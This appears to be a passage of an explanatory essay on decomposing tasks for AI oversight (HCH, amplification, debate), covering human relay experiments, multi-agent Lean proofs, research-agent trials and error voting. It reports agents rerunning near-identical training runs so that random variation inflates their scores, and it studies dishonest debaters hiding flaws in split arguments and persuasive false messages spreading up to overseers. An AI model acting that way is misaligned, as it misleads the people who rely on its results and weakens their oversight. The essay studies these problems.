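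Other relays went better. In three attempts at a puzzle called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and solved it. Thirteen attempts at another puzzle ended with a result that was off by only 0.00000001. One player recalled sometimes getting a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that required no knowledge of the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

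John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, heard a less favourable account from another participant, who said that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Such a success shows that one programmer was fast, but it provides no evidence about decomposition. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted before any relay took place that something like this might happen. Shah later recalled feeling that thirty-minute turns would have worked much better, even on somewhat harder problems.

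### Trees and single steps

Every player in a relay inherits the whole problem, unlike a copy in HCH. In 2019 Ought ran experiments with Mosaic, software that divides a task into a tree of subtasks and shows each participant only one. Participants don't have to catch up on ten pages of notes, but someone has to write subtasks that make sense by themselves. Ought pointed out that the relay results become less relevant if this kind of decomposition turns out to matter.

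In a related experiment that Ought published in January 2020, people judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The group could reject some false claims because the arguments for them contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

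Ought later replaced the people with language models. In a 2023 study, programmers split a question about a scientific paper into smaller questions for a model, looked for the step where the answer went wrong, and then split or rewrote that step. The share of correct descriptions of the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70% on questions about whether patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers on language processing. The programmers worked out these decompositions by hand, one task at a time, after watching earlier versions fail, so the results are good evidence that the right decomposition is valuable, but not that models can find it.

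### What companies suggest

Wentworth argued in 2022 that the relay's failure was predictable, because ordinary companies already show how badly people split up thinking. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He wrote that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and try to help, but their organisations are often incompetent because good coordination and clean divisions between jobs are scarce.

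One of Wentworth's examples is a contract written by a business owner who doesn't know the law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the business needs. He expects it to be worse than one written by an owner who is also an expert in contract law. He had seen the same thing happen with product designers and engineers. Companies would pay a lot for a general solution, but he thinks they still don't have one after centuries of trying.

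An engineer in the same discussion had worked in many teams of about ten people. Team members had to keep explaining things to each other until they all understood much of the project, because the best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm. The engineer expected such a project to collapse if it were given to a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

Another commenter objected that more valuable companies tend to have more employees, so dividing work must help. Wentworth replied that companies often succeed first and hire afterwards, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He also pointed out that a hundred people can do anything that one person can do in a month, by letting one of them do it. A group's success supports Christiano's idea only if no one in the group does a large piece of the work.

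Assembly lines pass this test, as Wentworth accepts, and de Prony's hairdressers would too. But a general method has to work on nearly every problem, and a project can fail if nobody can split a single essential piece. Wentworth was much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the physical world.

### Copies that want the same thing

Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth was relying too much on human organisations. In economic theory, most of their waste comes from conflicts of interest. Employees hide mistakes, departments compete for money, and sellers ask for more than the lowest price they would accept. Most of the waste in these models would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing, as copies of one person nearly do. An unlimited supply of copies also means there are always enough coordinators.

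Wentworth answered that a group with a shared goal still has to work out which members' contributions led to a good or bad result, which is the problem of credit assignment. He had worked at startups where about twenty people mostly wanted the same thing but still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks prices are at least as important for the information they carry as for reconciling different interests, the role economists usually give them.

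A third participant supported this with an example from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates had spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They trusted each other to report risks honestly, but the charge still saved a lot of time, because it's hard to know how much an outing is worth to someone else.

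Dai accepted the example but replied, without much confidence, that gathering such information just takes a lot of work, which matters less when labour is free. The relay with 41 players gives Wentworth some support, since none of them had anything to gain from hiding the bug. They could use Project Euler to check whether their final number was right, but not to find which line to fix.

Shah raised a difference that matters more for a lookup table. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, whereas copies of one AI model can all use a procedure that somebody has worked out once. Wentworth agreed, but thought that if this was what would make HCH work, it should be central to the proposal and people should be testing it. A lookup table consists entirely of such a procedure, but the relay players had almost none, so their failure is weak evidence of how well a carefully designed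 table would work.

### Dividing a proof that already exists

Teams of AI agents now write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that gives them help the relay players lacked. A program checks every step and reports any that fail. An agent can also rely on another agent's theorem without reading its proof. The theorem's statement works much like a pointer, because it contains everything the agent needs to know.

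Even so, the agents need a good way to divide the work. In 2026 Anthropic used dozens of agents running its model Claude to translate a known proof of Fermat's last theorem into Lean. The first teams of agents made some progress, but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Their work made up only about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

The agents succeeded after they switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a research group there, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, which people and agents can work on in parallel. Agents use the tree to choose what to prove next. Each theorem also has a separate description in ordinary English, which helps agents find results they can reuse. The agents wrote and checked the intermediate statements themselves,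 and by the second day they had proved about 2,100 theorems, according to Anthropic. A researcher occasionally told them which parts to do first.

They finished in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. Including failed attempts, they produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem, so a step that looks small in the outline of the proof could take as much writing as a long novel.

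*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the startup Axiom, describes an even larger project, translating the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around a hundred mathematicians. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's engineers and mathematicians, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

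Axiom gave the agents an initial blueprint with 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the work consisted of about 380 smaller tasks. If so, the average task covered about 40 pages of the original proof. The finished code contains 2.05 million definitions, theorems and similar items, with an average length of 21 lines.

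In another project, Axiom's agents translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry. An Axiom researcher told Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom imposed only a loose hierarchy and that the agents found many of their own tasks.

Lean solves part of Wentworth's credit problem, because a failed check identifies a particular step. For example, the translation of the group classification exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published proofs. The most serious, in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, required a different approach and led to a new theorem. But a proof can pass every check and still be useless if an agent has written down the wrong definition or statement, so somebody has to judge the definitions and statements separately.

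These projects also started from arguments that mathematicians had spent decades dividing into papers, theorems and smaller lemmas. The agents had to divide the arguments much further and repair some of the pieces, but they knew from the start which large results to aim for. A table of general reasoning moves wouldn't have this large advantage on a new problem.

### Ten thousand agents and an open problem

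No such plan existed for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved in September 2026 that the equations can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

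OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and it encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, in which the fluid has no viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to start from.

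After some time, OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. The group that found the proof had received some of these ideas. TechSpot reported that Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared the process to a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups. One branch of the search could use what another had learned, which the commenter who wanted a "wide" state of mind thought a simple tree would prevent.

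The proof took about 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Each of the 10,000 agents averaged 270 messages and 13 million tokens, or about 48,000 tokens per message, which is the length of a short book.

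This is strong evidence that a large group can find something new when its members are powerful. It shows that many agents with one goal don't have to end up like the relay players. It doesn't show how small the members could be, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the agents within a group split up the proof. People also made some of the larger decisions. They chose the problems, noticed that the easier result made Navier–Stokes more promising, and moved the agents.

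### Research without a proof checker

AI research is harder to divide this way, because no program can confirm that a question was worth asking or that an experiment answers it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data.

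For each question, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate funds for experiments. It could hand parts of the work to subagents. The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one fault in the software that ran them. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

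The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signals existed.

One subagent had a properly self-contained task, which was to judge the finished paper as a conference reviewer would, seeing only the paper and a review form. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the lead agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Separating criticism from writing worked fairly well here, but the lead agents chose poorly how to act on the criticism. Both papers were bad, so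 we can't tell from this trial whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had almost all the same problems.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI with a clearer measure of success. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method, unknown to both, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent did everything from the first idea to the final write-up, with 3,000 hours of graphics processor time.

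Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above average, even though nothing has improved. A group of copies could easily make this mistake, because each run looks harmless by itself and the error is in choosing the best one.

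Inventing the method was difficult, and so was carrying out the project well. Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training and knew its central idea, but they still failed to match its result.

Agents do better at improving a number that a program can measure. In tests by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents tried to train a small language model as fast as possible. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment of this kind among those in which agents beat a human baseline. But none of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

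OpenAI's researchers mostly give agents tasks that would take a person several hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. The researchers responsible for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

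The research trials show that agents are weak at choosing and judging research directions, but this weakness may not last. The trials also provide little evidence about large teams, because Epoch AI gave the whole project to one agent, and Kirgis and colleagues put one agent in charge of a few helpers. Nobody in these trials gave 10,000 agents an open-ended question and a way to share what they learned.

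### The size of the pieces

Nearly all these trials used far larger pieces than Christiano's proposal allows:

| Trial | How the work was divided | Smallest unit |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | One player after another | A person for ten minutes, with up to ten pages of notes |
| Mosaic | A tree of subtasks | A person with one self-contained subtask |
| Film reviews | One step of an argument each | A person judging a claim and its evidence |
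| Ought's language models | Steps chosen by programmers | One model call, on a short passage or more |
| Fermat's last theorem | A shared map of statements | An agent proving one theorem, about 200,000 tokens |
| Finite simple groups | A blueprint with 108 milestones | An agent on a task covering about 40 pages |
| Navier–Stokes | Groups with different versions and approaches | An agent producing about 13 million tokens |
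| Open-ended questions | A lead agent with subagents | A subagent reading a whole paper |
| New training method | No division | One agent doing the whole project |

Ten pages of notes contain roughly 27,500 characters. At one bit per character, that is about a thousand times as much information as a query from a list of 10^8. The AI agents could take in even more, and each had a large model's worldview before it read anything. These trials therefore tested dividing labour among capable workers, whether people or models, not replacing a capable worker with many tiny queries.

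The film-review experiment comes closest to the size of Christiano's queries. A claim and a short quotation totalling forty words would carry about 220 bits, a little over twice his upper figure of 100. This was also the trial in which people had trouble agreeing about single steps, even though they were using their full common sense.

Lean works in much smaller steps than the agents do. Its core is a fairly small program that applies fixed rules to expressions and compares the results. Copies with pointers and a table of those rules could in principle check all 43.1 million lines of the group classification, although very slowly. So a fixed table could check the proofs in these mathematical projects, but only large models have found them.

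## Errors and cost as the tree grows

A tree of short queries needs far more steps than a person would for the same job, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each step goes wrong once in 1,000 times, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

Voting greatly reduces errors. If three copies do each step and the majority wins, a step fails only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about three times in a million.

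| Copies per step | A step fails | 10,000 steps succeed | A million steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | practically never |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 97% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 99% |

Training in rounds makes errors grow even faster, because each round builds on the one before. If an answer depends on ten earlier answers that are each wrong 1% of the time, it is wrong about 10% of the time. After another round, it is wrong 63% of the time, and after a third, nearly every answer is wrong. But if three copies first vote on each of the ten answers, the error in each falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the combined answer is wrong only 0.3% of the time, so the next round starts from more reliable answers than the last one did.

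### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a system called MAKER. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Leading models of the time failed beyond about six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

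MAKER made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call included the rules, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. MAKER repeated the call until one reply was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confusion. It completed the puzzle without an error.

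If a single reply is right with probability p, and the wrong replies all agree with each other, the right one wins by k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If one reply in 1,000 is wrong and a reply needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong reply wins about once in a billion steps. Raising the required lead by one vote makes this roughly a thousand times rarer, so a task with a thousand times as many steps needs only one more vote to keep about the same risk of error.

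Voting requires small pieces. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, two replies would rarely match exactly, and the system would have to ask repeatedly. The formulas of Meyerson and colleagues imply that, with one error per 100 steps, a million-step task would cost more than 10,000 times as much with 1,000 steps per call as with one. Christiano wanted tiny queries for security, but they also keep the cost of voting low.

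MAKER's queries are close to the size he had in mind. Twenty disks on three pegs have 3^20 possible positions, so specifying one takes about 32 bits, and the rest of the prompt hardly changes. A table with 1,048,575 rows, one for each move in the solution, could have replaced the model.

However, the researchers supplied the plan. Every prompt told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. Models often suggest this strategy when they aren't given one, but MAKER didn't have to find it. Meyerson and colleagues leave finding such strategies to future work, though they made a start with multiplication, where the agents also voted on how to split each problem. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.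 But multiplication has a well-known decomposition, so this doesn't show that voting can find a new one.

### A wrong row is wrong in every copy

Even in MAKER, errors weren't fully independent. One move took 18 votes to settle, because the model kept reading the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. It mistook the bottom disk, number 14, for the top one and tried to put disk 13 on it. Voting eventually produced the right move, since the model still got it right more often than not.

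Adding more votes can't correct an error in a lookup table, because every copy of the table contains the same error. In the earlier example of multiplying 351 by 5,019, if the row for 5 × 9 contained 54 instead of 45, a thousand copies would all give 1,761,759 instead of 1,761,669.

Saunders suggested adding rephrased versions of each question. In this example, copies could also multiply 5,019 by 351. That order uses the row for 9 × 5 instead of the faulty row for 5 × 9, so it gives the right answer. The disagreement between the two results shows that there is an error, but not which result is right. If the writer thinks that nine fives are 54, both rows will be wrong. Duplicates also take up space, so with ten versions of every question, a table of 10^8 rows covers only 10^7 questions.

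He also suggested adding sanity checks. A traditional one for multiplication is to add up the digits of each number and compare remainders after dividing by nine. This catches most random slips, but it misses this one, because swapping the digits of 45 changes the result by a multiple of nine. Each check catches only certain kinds of mistake, and somebody has to think of it beforehand.

A fixed table also has an advantage over a person, because its reliability depends on how many different rows a task uses, not on how many steps it takes. If one row in 1,000 is wrong, a task that uses 10,000 different rows will almost certainly use a wrong one. A task that uses 100 rows a million times each has a 90% chance of using no wrong rows. Once somebody corrects a row, it stays correct in every later calculation. The 2,500 rows for multiplication are few enough to check them all.

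For a larger table, several people can answer each row and vote. If three writers fill in each of 10^8 rows and each errs independently once in 1,000 times, about 300 rows will be wrong instead of 100,000. At Saunders's ten minutes per row, this would take 30,000 person-years. Here again the errors may not be independent, because three careful people may all misread the same ambiguous fragment.

Voting also requires a way to tell when answers match. MAKER could compare moves exactly, but two good designs for an experiment may have nothing in common. Christiano gives the example of a copy that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can neither agree on a good answer nor tell good answers from bad, voting can't reduce the error below 1%. For open-ended work, the table would therefore need rows for judging and merging proposals, which brings back all the difficulties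 of taste.

A bad final result may not help people correct the table either. One commenter pointed out that when a sentence is badly translated, there is no obvious way to tell which of the many subquestions caused the error. The programmers in Ought's relay had the same trouble with a single faulty line of code.

### Messages that survive because they persuade

Wentworth worries about errors that spread because they are convincing. A copy far down the tree might ignore its question, reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and add an argument. If the argument is persuasive, each copy that reads it will pass it on, whether or not it's true.

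Suppose a tree has a million copies at the bottom and six levels above them. A thousand of those copies make a mistake, and one of the mistakes is an urgent argument of this kind. At each level, readers pass on an ordinary mistake 10% of the time and the argument 90% of the time. An ordinary mistake then has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the top, while the argument has a 53% chance. The person at the top is about 500 times as likely to receive the argument as to receive at least one of the other 999 mistakes. Nobody has to intend this, and the effect grows with the tree, because a larger tree has more messages to select from and those that reach the top are more persuasive.

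Short queries weaken the effect. A row for a yes-or-no question can reject any other reply, and 27 bits leave little room for rhetoric. But an open question may be answered with a pointer to an argument of any length. Another commenter suggested letting copies test claims by experiment, which would filter out even persuasive false claims. Wentworth expects people to avoid experiments that might prove them wrong. Pride can't affect a table once it is written, but its writers could still leave out awkward questions.

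Christiano had listed the same danger. He thinks the group can probably overcome it by applying its methods against errors and attacks to whole groups as well as to individuals, but says the tools to analyse this are missing.

He also warned that correct steps can combine badly. For example, one copy may ask for a description of what the user wants, and another may search for the plan that scores best against that description. The search then favours plans whose scores are too high. If 1,000 plans are equally good and each score is off by a random amount, the top plan's score will be too high by more than three times the typical error. This overestimate grows as the search covers more plans.

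Neither row is wrong by itself, so people who check rows one at a time will approve both. They can't check every combination either. A table with 10^8 rows has 5 × 10^15 pairs, which would take ten people 2.5 billion years to test at a combined two million a year. Christiano concludes that overseers need to understand which kinds of search are dangerous, not just be sensible, and he considers this an open theoretical problem.

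### Flaws that nobody can locate

People can also know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after testing debate with people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often break a false answer into many plausible claims, only a few of which were wrong. The honest debater knew that the answer was false but couldn't say which claim to attack.

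Logic shows how to construct such an argument. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these must be false, but people can't tell which unless they know whether A is true. The debater can split both claims again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random will find the false one about 5% of the time. If a tenth of the claims were false, the same 50 checks would miss every false claim only once in 200 attempts.

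Barnes and Christiano also use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody knows. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest one can't tell which to attack without knowing where the factors are. The earlier example of counting primes below a million worked only because a debater could find the false half. Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is unusually hard. They saw no equally simple answer to the physics arguments.

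These arguments matter because honest arguments can look like them. A true answer may also depend on a thousand claims, and an opponent can always say that one of them is probably wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore think people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or so robust that it would take many flaws to overturn it. In theory, this reduces debate from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, which is close to NP, so the debaters can settle only questions for which they could have written out the whole argument anyway.

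Amplification has an equivalent problem. A copy may break a question into subquestions, some of which the current model can't answer. The final answer will then be unreliable, and people may be unable to tell this tree from a good one without expanding all of it. A table has the same problem whenever its rows contain subquestions chosen for their form, regardless of whether anyone can answer them.

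*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. Alice, the prover, splits her answer into claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until a person can check what remains. Alice earns a reward if she was right about the direction of Bob's error.

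Suppose that Alice makes ten claims and one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true and that they are certainly not all true. If Alice bets that one of his figures is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing and the hidden flaw no longer helps her. If she does know the answers and Bob gives a low probability to a true claim, she can gain by betting that his figure is too low.

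Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can match Alice on average without using much more computation than she does. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win applies only to stable arguments. An argument is stable if, when each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because 100 separate 1% risks of error can add up to a 100% risk.

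The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. This is safe, but it excludes many careful chains of reasoning. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a program can check every line. The problem is worst where each step needs human judgement. The method works best with few claims at a time. Going from two claims per round to ten multiplies the theorem's limit on Bob's computation by more than 80 million. One researcher praised the formal work but thought it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for decomposition.

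### Paying for the tree

If every question leads to b subquestions and the tree has d levels below the first question, there are b^d questions at the bottom. Here is how long they would take at a million lookups per second:

| Subquestions per question | Levels | Questions at the bottom | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | about a million | 1 second |
| 10 | 10 | 10^10 | 3 hours |
| 10 | 20 | 10^20 | 3 million years |

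If voting means that every copy asks each subquestion three times, a tree with 20 levels becomes 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, times as large. Settling each reply by a vote before passing it up, as MAKER does with its moves, only triples the work. Budgets can keep a tree from growing too large, but a tree may run out of budget before it produces an answer.

Christiano doesn't require anyone to run the full tree, because distillation replaces nearly all of it. If an overseer splits each question into ten parts and the current network answers them, each training example needs about 11 calls, however deep the imagined tree has become. Ten rounds of 100,000 examples each take 11 million calls, while running the corresponding ten-level tree once would take more than ten billion.

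OpenAI gives the example of finding the shortest route between two points by joining shorter routes. Putting all the pieces together by hand would take exponentially long. Christiano thinks an inefficient tree mainly increases the number of rounds, and that the speed of training depends more on how quickly the network can learn new material. This assumes that the network can learn the answers. If they follow no pattern simpler than the tree itself, the network will have nothing to compress. Every copy of the network will also make the same mistakes, so voting among copies may help little more than voting among copies of a table.

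Dai asked how this could work for searches, where people most need creative insight. Saunders answered that the system could first search exhaustively on small problems, learn shortcuts from the results, and use them on larger ones. In Dai's counterexample, a network has learned to find hidden strings of 20 digits, each 0 or 1, by using a clue in the problem that nearly always reveals the first digit. An overseer who now needs a string of 21 digits asks one copy for a solution that starts with 0 and another for a solution that starts with 1. The shortcut reveals only the first digit, which the overseer has already fixed, so each copy may have to try a million strings to find the other 20.

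Saunders suggested also training the network to estimate how likely each beginning is to lead to a solution, so that the overseer can try the better one first. This restores the shortcut. But Dai pointed out that the network might have learned something else, such as a procedure for producing a list of good guesses, and the overseer wouldn't know how to apply it to the larger problem. The overseer can use a shortcut only if some row contains a request for it. Saunders thought it might be enough if some shortcuts carried over, but wasn't sure that this solved the problem completely.

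### Competing with ordinary training

Christiano compares amplification with particular methods of reinforcement learning and wants a safe version that works nearly as well. He thinks copying human experts is a different technique with its own problems, not all of which have clean answers. Dai considers this comparison too narrow, because a rival could use amplification with larger pieces and keep abilities such as knowing French, using common sense and understanding what people mean. Dai therefore argues that, at best, amplification can be safe if the pieces are small enough or match the best systems if they are large enough, but not both.

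Dai's doubt about slow manual programming goes further, because it applies even if splitting a task into small pieces loses nothing. If the overseer has to understand everything in the network, and so in effect programs it through small adjustments, writing the program directly would probably be quicker. Letting AI systems design other systems freely would be quicker still. Dai assumes that even this would be slower than ordinary machine learning, since otherwise people would already be building AI that way. By this argument, amplification is the slowest of the four approaches.

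The argument holds only if the overseer must understand everything. Distillation was supposed to provide speed by finding patterns that no overseer had spelled out, and Dai accepts that the comparison with manual programming would fail if there were a safe way to do this.
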